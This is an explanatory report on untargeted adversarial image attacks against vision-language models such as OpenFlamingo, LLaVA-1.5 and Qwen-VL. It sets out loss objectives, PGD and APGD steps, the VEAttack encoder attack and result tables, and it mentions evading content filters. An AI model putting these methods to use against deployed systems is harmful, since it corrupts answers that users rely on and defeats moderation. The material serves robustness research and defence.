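# Untargeted adversarial images against vision-language models and the applications built on them

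## What an untargeted attack on a vision-language model is

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and writes text, such as a caption or an answer to a question about the image. An adversarial image is one that someone has altered to make a model err, usually too slightly for a person to notice. The attack is untargeted if any wrong answer counts as success, whereas a targeted attack must produce an output chosen in advance.

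Schlarmann and Hein (2023) give a typical example of an untargeted attack in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*. They used OpenFlamingo, an open model with nine billion parameters, which captioned a photograph of horses "A herd of horses grazing in a field." After they changed the photograph's colour values, none by more than 1/255 of the full range, the model wrote "A giraffe in an enclosure is attempting to drink from a bucket." The attack was untargeted because they computed the changes only to make a correct caption improbable and did not choose what the model would write instead.

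### From pixels to words

Most current vision-language models have three parts: a vision encoder, a small connecting layer and a large language model. LLaVA, the open model introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), has about the simplest version of this design. Its vision encoder is a copy of CLIP, a network trained earlier to match pictures with captions. The encoder cuts the image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and returns one vector, called a patch token, for each square. An image 224 pixels by 224 pixels gives a grid of 16 by 16 squares, and so 256 patch tokens. CLIP also returns a class token, a single vector that summarizes the whole image, but *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that vision-language models typically use the patch tokens.

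A patch token has the wrong length and the wrong meaning for a language model, so a projection layer converts it. In the first LLaVA, this layer was one learned matrix $W$, which turns the patch tokens $Z$ into $H = WZ$. Each column of $H$ has the same length as the vectors that stand for words. The converted vectors then enter the language model's context like the vector of any other token, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes for the Qwen 2.5 VL models. In the usual formulation, which the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) sets out, the model takes in both visual and text tokens but has to produce only text.

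Newer models vary the middle of this path. Gemma 3 turns an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patch vectors, then averages neighbouring vectors to leave 256, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-layer network that compresses each block of four visual features into one token. OpenFlamingo differs more, since its language model receives the image features through extra attention layers instead of in the same sequence as the words. In all of these models, an attacker's changes to the pixels affect the text through the vision encoder.

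The language model then writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For an image $v$, a prompt $t$ and an answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_N$, the probability of the whole answer is

$$p(y \mid v, t) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, v, t),$$

where $y_{<i}$ means the tokens already written. Take an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The product is 0.36. If an altered image cuts the first factor to 0.01 and leaves the others alone, the product drops to 0.004. Each token also depends on the ones before it, so a caption that has begun with a giraffe tends to go on about the giraffe. Attackers usually work with the negative logarithm of this probability, the loss, which in the example rises from about 1.0 to 5.5.

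### The attacker's goal, budget and knowledge

The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and a full definition of an untargeted attack must specify all three. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) gives the standard form of the goal, which is to find, among all alterations $\delta$ that change no pixel value by more than $\varepsilon$, the one that gives the reference answer the highest loss. The reference answer is a correct caption or reply that the attacker already has.

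An attack can succeed by that formula without producing a wrong answer. An image classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, so it is either right or wrong, but captions have no such list. In *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) noted that if every caption counted as a class, the classes could outnumber the training images, and many would mean the same thing. A model driven away from "a herd of horses grazing in a field" could in principle reply "several horses eating grass" and be right. The choice of reference answer matters too. For VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about photographs, ten people answered each question, and often one or more of them wrote "unanswerable". Schlarmann and Hein attacked that answer only if more than half of the ten had given it, and otherwise attacked a different one.

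The perturbation budget, ε, is the most an attacker may change any value in the image, though the attacker may change every pixel at once. An ordinary digital image stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. With ε = 1/255, the smallest change an 8-bit image can hold, a red value of 120 may become 119 or 121. With 4/255 it may become any value from 116 to 124, and with 16/255 any value from 104 to 136. Schlarmann and Hein describe changes at 1/255 and 4/255 as hardly visible, especially at 1/255, and consider 16/255 large.

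That last point largely explains why such small changes can have any effect. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) makes the argument for a single unit that computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The growth is proportional to $n$, even though no input moves by more than ε. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If the weights average 0.01 in size, an ε of 1/255 moves the sum by about 5.9. Random noise of the same strength would mostly cancel out and move the sum by about 0.015. A deep network is not one weighted sum, but the paper conjectured that networks behave linearly enough for the argument to carry over, and took the success of its own very simple attack as evidence.

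A cap on how much each pixel can change only approximates "looks the same to a person". *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this kind of cap standard, but also called for fuller measures of visual similarity. Most of the literature has kept the cap because it is easy to state and enforce.

Attackers differ in how much of the model they have access to. A white-box attacker has all the model's weights, as anyone can with an openly released model. A grey-box attacker has only part of the model. Mei and colleagues study an attacker who has only the vision encoder and doesn't know what the user will ask or the right answer. This is realistic because developers reuse public encoders. Liu and colleagues kept CLIP's weights frozen throughout LLaVA's training, so anyone who downloads CLIP has LLaVA's exact vision encoder. The developers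 of Qwen3-VL started from a public encoder, SigLIP-2, and trained it further, so the public copy is closely related to the model's encoder but not identical.

A black-box attacker has no access to the model's internals. The survey *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two methods for such an attacker. The attacker can send the model many images and adjust them according to its replies, or compute the attack on an open surrogate model and hope that it transfers. Malik and colleagues also use "black-box" for an attacker who has all the weights but does not know that the operator randomly transforms each image before the model receives it. In this report's terms, that attacker is close to white-box.

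### Targeted attacks, jailbreaks and injected instructions

In a targeted attack, the attacker instead picks a text and alters the image to lower that text's loss. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), an altered picture of a military tank makes a model describe an ambulance. Schlarmann and Hein made OpenFlamingo produce the sentence "Please reset your password" for unrelated photographs. Producing a chosen text takes many more steps than causing an arbitrary error. On 100 images at ε = 1/255, their optimisation lowered the captions' quality score from 73.88 after one step to 38.57 after ten, but no targeted attack had succeeded by then. The targeted success rate was 12% after 100 steps and 83% after 5,000.

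Jailbreaking, by contrast, aims to produce output that the model's developer has trained it to refuse, though it can also use an altered image. Malik and colleagues test jailbreaks that pair a harmful request with an image optimised to elicit toxic text. Dai and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from what they call camouflage attacks, which make a model output false information, and from exploitation attacks, which raise the cost of running it. An untargeted attack belongs in the camouflage category. The wrong answer need not be offensive or break any rule. It may be an ordinary sentence about a giraffe, which a filter for harmful content would probably not block.

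An untargeted attack differs from prompt injection, in which the image contains instructions, as readable text or in a hidden form, and the model follows them instead of the user's. An untargeted adversarial image contains no instructions, so the model still attempts the user's task, but with a corrupted image.

These attacks also differ in who sends the image. Somebody who jailbreaks a model is usually its user, who made or fetched the altered image and can tolerate visible noise. Schlarmann and Hein studied the case in which a malicious third party publishes the image and an honest user unknowingly passes it to the model. They limited the alteration to 1/255 and 4/255 so that the user would not notice it, whereas contemporary jailbreak studies used 16/255 or set no limit. Most untargeted attacks make sense only in this second case, since users rarely want wrong answers to their own questions.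 Content filters are an exception, because the person who uploads the picture may well want the model to misdescribe it.

### From classifiers to captions

Research on adversarial images began with image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" for images with hardly perceptible alterations that a network misclassifies. They described their method as maximising the network's error, but they formulated a targeted problem, which was to find the smallest alteration that makes the classifier output a given label. Their best-known altered images, including photographs that the classifier AlexNet had originally labelled correctly, were all classified as "ostrich". They also found that adversarial images made for one network can fool others. On handwritten digits, images computed for one small network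 produced error rates between 2% and 87% on others, depending on the pair.

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the first simple untargeted attack. It computes which direction of change in each pixel would raise the loss on the true label, then moves every pixel by ε in that direction, once. On handwritten digits, with a very large ε of 0.25, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. Training on such images reduced the error rate to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues replaced the single step with many small ones, bringing the image back within the budget after each step. This method, projected gradient descent (PGD), is still the basis of most attacks in this field. They treated attack and defence as one problem in which the attacker maximises the loss and the developer trains the network to minimise that maximum. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks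 kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits, but only 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs.

In the same year, researchers extended the attacks to models that produce language. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*, attacked a model that captions separate regions of an image and two models that answer questions, with success rates above 90%. Their attacks tended to fail when the target answer did not fit the question, because of the language prior, which is what a model can guess from the question alone. In a separate study, Chen and colleagues turned a caption about a stop sign into one about a brown teddy bear on a bed, and reported 95.8% success with target captions picked at random. Both studies concentrated on targeted attacks, which Chen and colleagues said they preferred as the harder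 problem. In 2023, Schlarmann and Hein ran both targeted and untargeted attacks against a model built on a large language model. Malik and colleagues still use essentially the same untargeted objective in 2026.

### How studies score the damage

For captions the usual measure is CIDEr, from Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*. It compares a model's caption with several that people wrote for the same image. The method reduces words to their stems and lists every sequence of one to four words. Each sequence gets a weight, which grows with its frequency in the caption and shrinks with the number of images in the whole collection whose human captions contain it. "In a" therefore counts for little and "horse graze" for a lot. For each sequence length $n$ the score is the average cosine similarity between the weighted list $g^n(c)$ of the model's caption and the lists of the $m$ human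 ones,

$$\text{CIDEr}_n = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{g^n(c)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\|g^n(c)\|\,\|g^n(s_j)\|},$$

and the final figure is the mean over the four lengths. Published scores use a larger scale, on which 0 is the worst and good models exceed 100.

Schlarmann and Hein report that the best captioning model at the time of their study scored 155.1 on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, while human captions shuffled at random among the images scored 3.01. OpenFlamingo scored 84.01 on clean images, 9.59 under attack at 1/255, and 1.69 at 4/255, which is lower than the score for the shuffled captions.

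*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced VQA accuracy, the measure for short answers. Ten people answer each question, and a model's score is the number of people who gave the same answer as the model, divided by three and capped at 1. If two of the ten wrote "tan", a model that answers "tan" gets two thirds of a point. The comparison ignores capital letters, punctuation and articles but doesn't accept synonyms, so a correct answer in words that nobody used scores zero. Part of the drop measured in an attack study can therefore come from the model wording a correct answer differently.

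Attack success rate is the least comparable of the three measures, because studies define success differently. Xu and colleagues counted an attack on the region-captioning model as successful if any of the model's top five captions came close to the target text. By that rule, 99.65% of 5,000 attempts succeeded. When they required the top caption to match the target exactly, they could say only that more than half of the attempts succeeded for three of the five target captions. Schlarmann and Hein require the output to contain the complete target text. An untargeted attack has no target text, so researchers must either set a threshold for "wrong" or report how far the average score fell. Mei and colleagues report the fall in score. Their figure of 94.5% for captioning is the share of the score that the model lost, not the share of captions that were wrong.

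## Raising the loss on the correct answer

*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, defines the goal of an untargeted attack as making the output for the altered image as dissimilar as possible from the true output. This is hard to optimise directly because text consists of separate tokens. A slight change to the pixels usually leaves the words unchanged, so the attacker can't tell which further changes would help. The loss on a reference answer, however, changes slightly with every small change to the pixels. Attackers therefore raise that loss and hope this makes the text wrong.

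### The untargeted and the targeted objective

For an image $v$, a prompt $t$ and a reference answer $y$ of $N$ tokens, Schlarmann and Hein look for the alteration $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, v+\delta, t).$$

The condition under "max" is the perturbation budget, and the rest is the loss, written as a sum because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. For a targeted attack they put a chosen text $\hat{y}$ in place of the reference answer and make the same quantity as small as possible:

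$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(\hat{y}_i \mid \hat{y}_{<i}, v+\delta, t).$$

The targeted and untargeted problems differ only in the text and the sign, but only the targeted one has a loss threshold that guarantees success. If the attacker brings the loss on the target text below 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, the model gives the whole text a probability above one half, so every token in it also has a probability above one half. A model that always writes the most likely next token will then produce the target word for word. In the untargeted attack, even a high loss does not ensure that the model stops writing the reference answer. A ten-token caption in which every token has a probability of 0.4 has a loss of 9.2, and the model will still write it if no other token reaches 0.4 at any position.

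### One step of projected gradient descent

PGD approaches the maximum by repeating one small update. If $x_k$ is the image after $k$ steps, the next image is

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k))\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss on the reference answer, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection back into the budget. The attacker first runs the model on the current image, the prompt and the reference answer, which gives the loss. Backpropagation, the procedure that developers use to train networks, then yields the gradient, which is a list of how fast the loss would rise if each colour value in the image went up. A developer would use gradients to adjust the model's weights. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels.

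The attacker keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every colour value by the same amount. The budget limits each value separately, so changing one with little influence doesn't reduce how much the others can change. The projection then reduces any change larger than ε to ε.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, make adversarial images for training with a budget of 4/255 and ten steps of 1/255 per image. If a pixel has a red value of 120 and a higher value raises the loss, the first four steps bring it to 124. A fifth step would give 125, but the projection returns it to 124. Later, the sign of the gradient may flip because other pixels have changed, and the value then goes back to 123. The projection also keeps every value between 0 and 255. For a targeted attack, the attacker subtracts the step instead of adding it.

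PGD is sensitive to the step size. If the steps are too large, the values jump between the edges of the budget, and if they are too small, the attack ends before making much progress. APGD, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, adjusts the step size automatically, so the user sets only the number of steps. It starts with large steps and checks at intervals how many of the recent ones raised the loss. If too few did, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image found so far. Each step also continues part of the previous movement. Schlarmann and Hein reduced the initial step from 2ε, the full width of the permitted range, to ε because this made their attacks stronger.

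Following the gradient matters so much because an image has many values. If the score in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument is a sum of $n$ colour values with weights of equal size $w$, changing every value by $\varepsilon$ moves the score by $n\varepsilon w$ when the changes follow the gradient, but typically by only $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon w$ when their signs are random. The first is $\sqrt{n}$ times as large, or about 388 times for the 150,528 values of an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Random noise would have to change every value by 388/255, more than the whole range from black to white, to match a change of 1/255 that follows the gradient. The ratio grows with resolution and is about 582 for LLaVA-1.5, a later version of LLaVA that takes images of 336 by 336 pixels.

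The linear argument seems to apply only partly to vision-language models, which are not weighted sums. In Schlarmann and Hein's study, the first step of the attack could already change each pixel by the full 1/255 allowed, yet nine more steps under the same limit roughly halved the remaining CIDEr score. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from recomputing the gradient as the image changes, which a one-step attack cannot do.

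### High loss and wrong answers

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of the caption "a red bus" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, for a loss of 0.43. An attacker then alters the photograph so that the probability of "red" falls to 0.01 and the other two stay the same, which raises the loss to 4.82. The loss is the same whether most of the probability taken from "red" went to "crimson", which would give a correct caption, or to "yellow", which would give a wrong one.

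The loss can also keep rising after the output has stopped changing. If the attacker lowers the probability of "red" from 0.01 to 0.0001, the loss almost doubles, to 9.42. But the model had probably already stopped producing the word, so the extra steps may change nothing a user would see.

"Bus" keeps its probability of 0.9 in this example because the attacker supplies the correct preceding words when calculating each token's probability, a practice called teacher forcing. The 0.9 is the probability of "bus" after "a red", even if the model on its own would have written "a yellow" or "two men". The loss is therefore calculated on a text that the model may never begin to write.

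*Corrupted but Correct* (Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied the gap between loss and output in targeted attacks. The team altered 200 COCO photographs by up to 16/255 to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, write "A coconut." The loss on that text fell below 0.5 for 47 photographs, but for nine of them the model's freely written caption did not mention a coconut. This does not contradict the guarantee for losses below 0.69, which holds only if the attacker measures the loss in the same context in which the model writes. The team sorted the photographs by their loss in a first stage without a text prompt, whereas the model wrote its captions in response to one. Because a low loss measured this way does not guarantee the matching output, a study of untargeted attacks has to let the model write freely and score the text, rather than report the loss alone.

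### Suppressing one correct description among many

The "crimson" problem is worse with whole captions. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave this as their reason for not using the untargeted loss in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* They argued that an image has several correct descriptions, so a model that can no longer give one can still give another correct one. Instead, they raised the probability of a chosen sentence, and counted an attack as successful only if the model misidentified the main object. They also used an attack on the vision encoder, which needs no reference answer.

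The objection is logically sound, since the untargeted formula doesn't include the other descriptions. Schlarmann and Hein's experiments provide direct evidence on whether models fall back on those descriptions in practice. For each photograph, they attacked only one of the human-written captions, then used CIDEr to compare the model's output with all the human captions for that photograph, of which COCO supplies five. If the model had moved to a different correct description, its output would have resembled some of the other captions and kept a substantial part of the score.

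The researchers had full access to OpenFlamingo's weights and ran 500 steps of APGD, the most their resources allowed, on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. These included Flickr30k, a second collection of captioned photographs, and OK-VQA, whose questions require some outside knowledge.

| Dataset and measure | Clean images | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (CIDEr) | 84.01 | 9.59 | 1.69 |
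| Flickr30k (CIDEr) | 59.57 | 7.45 | 1.17 |
| OK-VQA (VQA accuracy, %) | 34.72 | 1.92 | 1.14 |
| VizWiz (VQA accuracy, %) | 17.94 | 3.05 | 2.06 |

At 4/255 the COCO score is below the 3.01 for shuffled human captions, so the model's captions matched the photographs no better than captions of other photographs. The low score was not due to accurate paraphrases. Schlarmann and Hein published a set of outputs not chosen for effect, and found that none described its image accurately. At the smaller budget, the model captioned a photograph of a plane taking off as "Abe Vigoda watching the Super Bowl".

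Unaltered examples in the prompt hardly protected OpenFlamingo, which can take several captioned pictures as a guide before the picture it has to describe. With four such examples, its clean COCO score rose to 94.56. The score was 11.30 when the attacker altered only the final picture, by 1/255, and 11.09 when the attacker altered the example pictures too.

The other descriptions vanish as well, probably because they depend on the same visual information. "A herd of horses grazing in a field" and "several horses eating grass" both become likely because the patch tokens indicate horses. The attacker's formula allows an alteration that leaves the second caption likely, but does not favor one. If the easiest way to make "horses" improbable is to corrupt what the language model receives from the vision encoder, every caption that mentions horses becomes less likely.

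### One reference answer or several

The objection becomes stronger again when the model is harder to attack. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues compared the one-caption attack of 2023 with a new one that tries several reference answers. For captioning, the new attack runs 100 steps of APGD against each of the five human captions in turn. It stops attacking a COCO photograph once its CIDEr score falls below 10. It then attacks the remaining photographs again with higher-precision arithmetic, using whichever human caption had given the lowest score.

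On 200 COCO photographs at 2/255, OpenFlamingo had a CIDEr score of 5.7 under the one-caption attack and 1.3 under the new one, so the choice of attack barely mattered. The researchers then replaced the model's vision encoder with one they had trained to resist adversarial images. With this encoder, the model scored 67.9 under the one-caption attack and 30.4 under the new one. At 4/255, the scores were 55.6 and 21.7. Testing the protected model with only the one-caption attack would have made its score under attack look more than twice as high as it was under the new one.

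The new attack took 40 minutes on average and the old one more than five hours, so extra computing does not explain the difference. But the two also differ in numerical precision and in their stages, and keeping the worst result of several attempts lowers the score in any case. The new attack's results show that the choice of caption can matter on a protected model. But because it still suppresses only one caption at a time, they don't measure how much of the remaining score came from the model switching to another correct description.

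Malik and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026 with LLaVA-1.5-7B, on 500 images per dataset. With the original CLIP encoder, 100 steps of APGD against one caption reduced COCO CIDEr from 121.30 to 12.86 at 4/255 and to 6.34 at 8/255. Attacking several captions at 8/255 reduced it to 1.63. With an encoder trained by the method from *Robust CLIP*, the scores at 8/255 were 48.55 for one caption and 17.91 for several.

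For short answers, however, attacking a single reference answer can fail even against an unprotected model. On VQAv2, a large set of questions about everyday photographs, Malik and colleagues attacked one answer per question, and accuracy fell from 75.46% to 28.40% with a budget of 4/255 and to 26.34% with 8/255. When they attacked several answers per question at 8/255, accuracy fell to zero. Part of this gap may come from the more exact arithmetic in the stronger attack. The scoring rule may also contribute, since any answer given by at least three of the ten people who answered a question earns full marks. If four people wrote "tan" and three wrote "beige", suppressing "tan" may lead the model to answer "beige", which also earns full marks.

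*Robust CLIP* deals with this by borrowing from targeted attacks. After trying the five most frequent human answers, Schlarmann and colleagues push the model towards the answer "Maybe", and on VQAv2 also towards "Word". Hardly anyone would answer a question about a photograph with "Word", so a model that gives this answer scores zero, whatever synonyms the correct answer has. This also covers the case that Dong and colleagues had in mind. The attack is still untargeted in purpose, because any other wrong answer would do.

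Researchers now often report both versions. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes one test that runs 100 steps against the first human caption or the most frequent answer, and another that runs 20 steps against each of up to five references and keeps the lowest score for each example.

### Why an arbitrary error is easier than a chosen one

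Schlarmann and Hein's comparison of the two attacks, on 100 COCO photographs at 1/255, shows how much sooner the untargeted one takes effect:

| APGD steps | CIDEr after the untargeted attack | Success of the targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.88 | 0% |
| 10 | 38.57 | 0% |
| 100 | 19.39 | 12% |
| 500 | 15.72 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 11.31 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 7.49 | 83% |

The sample is small. After 500 steps, CIDEr was 15.72 on these photographs and 9.59 on the larger set of 1,000, so differences of a few points mean little. The difference after ten steps is far larger.

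One column measures a falling average and the other an exact match, so comparing them does not show precisely how much easier the untargeted attack is. There are still good reasons to expect a large gap. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, chooses among 152,064 vocabulary entries at each position. An untargeted attacker succeeds if any wrong entry overtakes the right one at a word that matters, whereas a targeted attacker needs one particular entry to beat all the others at every position to the end of the text. Each token also depends on the earlier ones, which helps the untargeted attacker because a caption that starts wrongly tends to continue wrongly without further effort.

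If this explanation is right, longer targets should be harder to produce, and on the whole they are. With 500 steps at 1/255, Schlarmann and Hein made OpenFlamingo write "Please reset your password" for 51.66% of photographs, but "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" for only 4%. At 4/255 the rates were 100% and 83.8%. The two sentences differ in more than length, so length may not explain the whole gap. *Robust CLIP* tested six target texts on LLaVA-1.5 at 2/255, using 25 images for each. After 500 steps, the texts succeeded on between 7 and 25 images, with an average success rate of 59.3%. After 10,000 steps every attempt succeeded. An attacker with the weights of an unprotected model therefore mostly needs more computing time to get a chosen answer.

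Untargeted attacks also remain effective when more of their changes are undone. Schlarmann and Hein kept only the largest 60% of the changes in finished adversarial images. With the untargeted attack, CIDEr remained low, at 24.99 for the budget of 1/255 and 3.65 for 4/255. The targeted attack also remained strong at 4/255, but at 1/255 it needed more than 60% of its changes.

Liu and Cheung (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Large Vision-Language Models*, found a similar asymmetry in models that describe point clouds, which record an object as a set of points on its surface: suppressing the correct caption worked better than forcing a chosen one. They used the same two losses on captions, with a penalty for visible deformation. GPT-4 graded each caption from 0 to 100 by how many attributes of the object it matched. Suppressing the correct caption lowered the scores of two models,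 PointLLM from 46.6 to 31.8 and GPT4Point from 48.4 to 11.2. When Liu and Cheung aimed at a chosen caption instead, agreement with that caption rose from 4.0 to 9.6 for PointLLM and from 4.2 to 27.7 for GPT4Point. The targeted attack also distorted the objects more than twice as much, measured by the average distance between original and altered points. Liu and Cheung attribute the gap to the irregular way these models represent shapes, so its size may differ for photographs.

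### Replications on later models

Tests on LLaVA-1.5 have largely confirmed the main result of 2023. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports that LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder "almost completely fails" at 8/255, as Malik and colleagues also found. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reports a conflicting result, in which a PGD attack lowered LLaVA's accuracy by only 36 percentage points even when any pixel could take any value. An attacker with that much freedom could replace the whole picture, so the attack was probably weak.

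But LLaVA-1.5 uses the same CLIP encoder as OpenFlamingo, so these replications provide little evidence about models with other encoders. Researchers still use LLaVA-1.5 as their standard test model, although it dates from 2023. *PDA* (2026), for instance, presents a defence against PGD and runs its main tests on the two sizes of LLaVA-1.5.

Evidence on newer models comes mostly from different attacks. Arokiaraj and colleagues got Qwen2.5-VL to produce their target, a coconut, for only 38 of 200 photographs at a budget of 16/255, but they wanted a specific text and used their own two-stage procedure. *PA-Attack* (2026) tests Qwen3-VL-8B with an attack on the vision encoder that does not use the loss on the answer. At 8/255, the model's accuracy on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about real scenes, fell from 73.3% to 57.0%, a much smaller drop than LLaVA-1.5's at the same budget. The newer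 model may be more resistant, or the attack may do less harm because it does not use the language model's gradients. An APGD attack on Qwen3-VL's own answer loss, with several reference answers per question, would help to separate these explanations.

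## Disrupting internal features and raising uncertainty

To raise the loss on a correct answer, an attacker needs the question, the answer and the weights of the whole model. The resulting image also works best on the task the attacker computed it for. Mei and colleagues measured this on LLaVA-1.5-7B with a budget of 4/255. When they used APGD to suppress COCO captions, the CIDEr score fell from 115.5 to 13.1. When they suppressed answers to VQAv2 questions and then asked the model for captions, the score fell only to 58.5.

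Other attacks need no correct answer. They alter the image to push the model's internal features away from those it computes for the original. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) argued in *As Firm As Their Foundations* that such attacks should carry over between tasks, because models for many tasks reuse CLIP's features, even though each task has its own loss. They distorted the tokens in all twelve layers of a CLIP encoder, using 250 steps and a budget of 8/255. Attacks of this kind degraded more than 20 models that segment images, detect objects, write captions or answer questions, without using those models' own weights.

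### VEAttack step by step

VEAttack, which Mei and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses only the encoder's final patch tokens. The attacker first runs the original image $v$ through the encoder $f$ and stores the patch tokens $f(v)$. The attack then looks for the alteration that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; -\cos\big(f(v+\delta),\, f(v)\big).$$

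Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1 because they point the same way, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are at right angles and have a similarity of 0. At each step of an otherwise ordinary PGD attack, the attacker runs the altered image through the encoder, computes the similarity between the output and the stored tokens, and backpropagates to the pixels.

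If the attack starts with two identical images, their similarity is at its maximum of 1 and its gradient is zero, so the attacker has no direction to follow. Adding a little random noise solves this problem. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, which increases squared distance instead of reducing cosine similarity, adds noise with a standard deviation of only one millionth of the pixel range.

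Direction seems to matter more than distance, at least for captions. Hu and colleagues note that CLIP learned to match pictures with text by cosine similarity, so the direction of its vectors probably carries more of the meaning. Mei and colleagues add that an attack on distance may mostly change a few coordinates that hardly affect the projection layer's output. In their test on LLaVA-1.5-7B at 4/255, the cosine attack lowered COCO CIDEr to 7.1, while an attack on Euclidean distance lowered it to 39.6. On VQAv2, however, an attack on a third measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, did more damage than the cosine attack at the same budget, lowering accuracy to 33.2% rather than 38.4%.

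### How a change survives the projection layer

An attack on the encoder can only work if the language model receives the change. In the first LLaVA, whose projection layer is the single matrix $W$, a change of $\Delta Z$ in the patch tokens changes the language model's input by $W\Delta Z$, and Mei and colleagues prove that

$$\|W\,\Delta Z\|_F \;\ge\; \sigma_{\min}(W)\,\|\Delta Z\|_F.$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The smallest singular value, $\sigma_{\min}(W)$, is the smallest factor by which $W$ scales the length of any vector. LLaVA's projection turns vectors of 1,024 numbers into vectors of 4,096, so it can preserve every direction. Mei and colleagues measured a smallest singular value of about 0.597 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, so a change of size 10 in the patch tokens would reach the language model with a size of at least 5.97.

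The proof doesn't cover every model. LLaVA-1.5's projection has two layers with a nonlinear step between them, so a bound on one matrix is not enough. Gemma 3 averages neighbouring patch vectors, and a change that raises one vector and lowers its neighbour by the same amount disappears in the average.

More importantly, the bound does not show that changed features produce a wrong answer, which only experiments can show. It concerns the size of the change, but the answer depends on the direction of the change and on how the language model responds. For example, slightly cropping a photograph of horses changes its patch tokens, but "a herd of horses" usually remains a correct description. The bound also takes the size of $\Delta Z$ as given, so it doesn't establish how large a change an attacker can achieve within the budget.

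### The class token and the patch tokens

Some earlier attacks on the encoder targeted CLIP's class token. The language model usually doesn't read that token, so these attacks do harm only to the extent that the altered pixels also change the patch tokens. Mei and colleagues estimate how much the patch tokens change.

Their proof follows one attention layer, in which each token becomes its old value plus a weighted average of all the tokens. For a grid of 16 by 16 squares there are 257 tokens, including the class token. The proof assumes that attention is nearly uniform, so that each token gets a weight of about 1/257. If the attacker then moves the class token by a distance $D$, each patch token moves by at most about $3D/257$. Adding up the 256 squared movements and taking the root multiplies this by 16, which gives

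$$\frac{\|\Delta Z\|_F}{\|\Delta z_{\text{cls}}\|_2} \;\le\; \frac{3+\epsilon_V}{\sqrt{256}} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{16},$$

where $\epsilon_V$ is a small correction. An attack aimed directly at the patch tokens moves them by the full $D$, on the proof's further assumption that both attacks move their own target equally far.

The 3/16 ratio is a rough estimate. The numerator comes from setting the norm of one weight matrix to 1, but Mei and colleagues measured a norm of 1.23 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which raises the ratio to about 1/4. The estimate also assumes uniform attention, but real attention is often far from uniform.

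Their experiment supports the choice of patch tokens but shows a smaller difference. At 4/255, attacking only the class token reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's COCO CIDEr from 115.5 to 25.5, and attacking only the patch tokens reduced it to 7.1. The drop from the class-token attack was therefore 83% as large as the drop from the patch-token attack, far more than 3/16. At 2/255 the difference was larger, with scores of 43.6 and 10.8. Attacking both did less damage than attacking only the patch tokens, presumably because part of the budget went to a token that the language model never receives.

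### Damage and cost

For their main tests, Mei and colleagues ran 100 steps of 1/255 on the public CLIP encoder, with 500 randomly chosen images per test. They gave the altered images to OpenFlamingo-9B and to the two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, and averaged the scores of the three models:

| Dataset and measure | Clean images | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | Share of score lost at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
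| COCO (CIDEr) | 104.8 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 94.5% |
| Flickr30k (CIDEr) | 71.6 | 9.5 | 5.1 | 92.9% |
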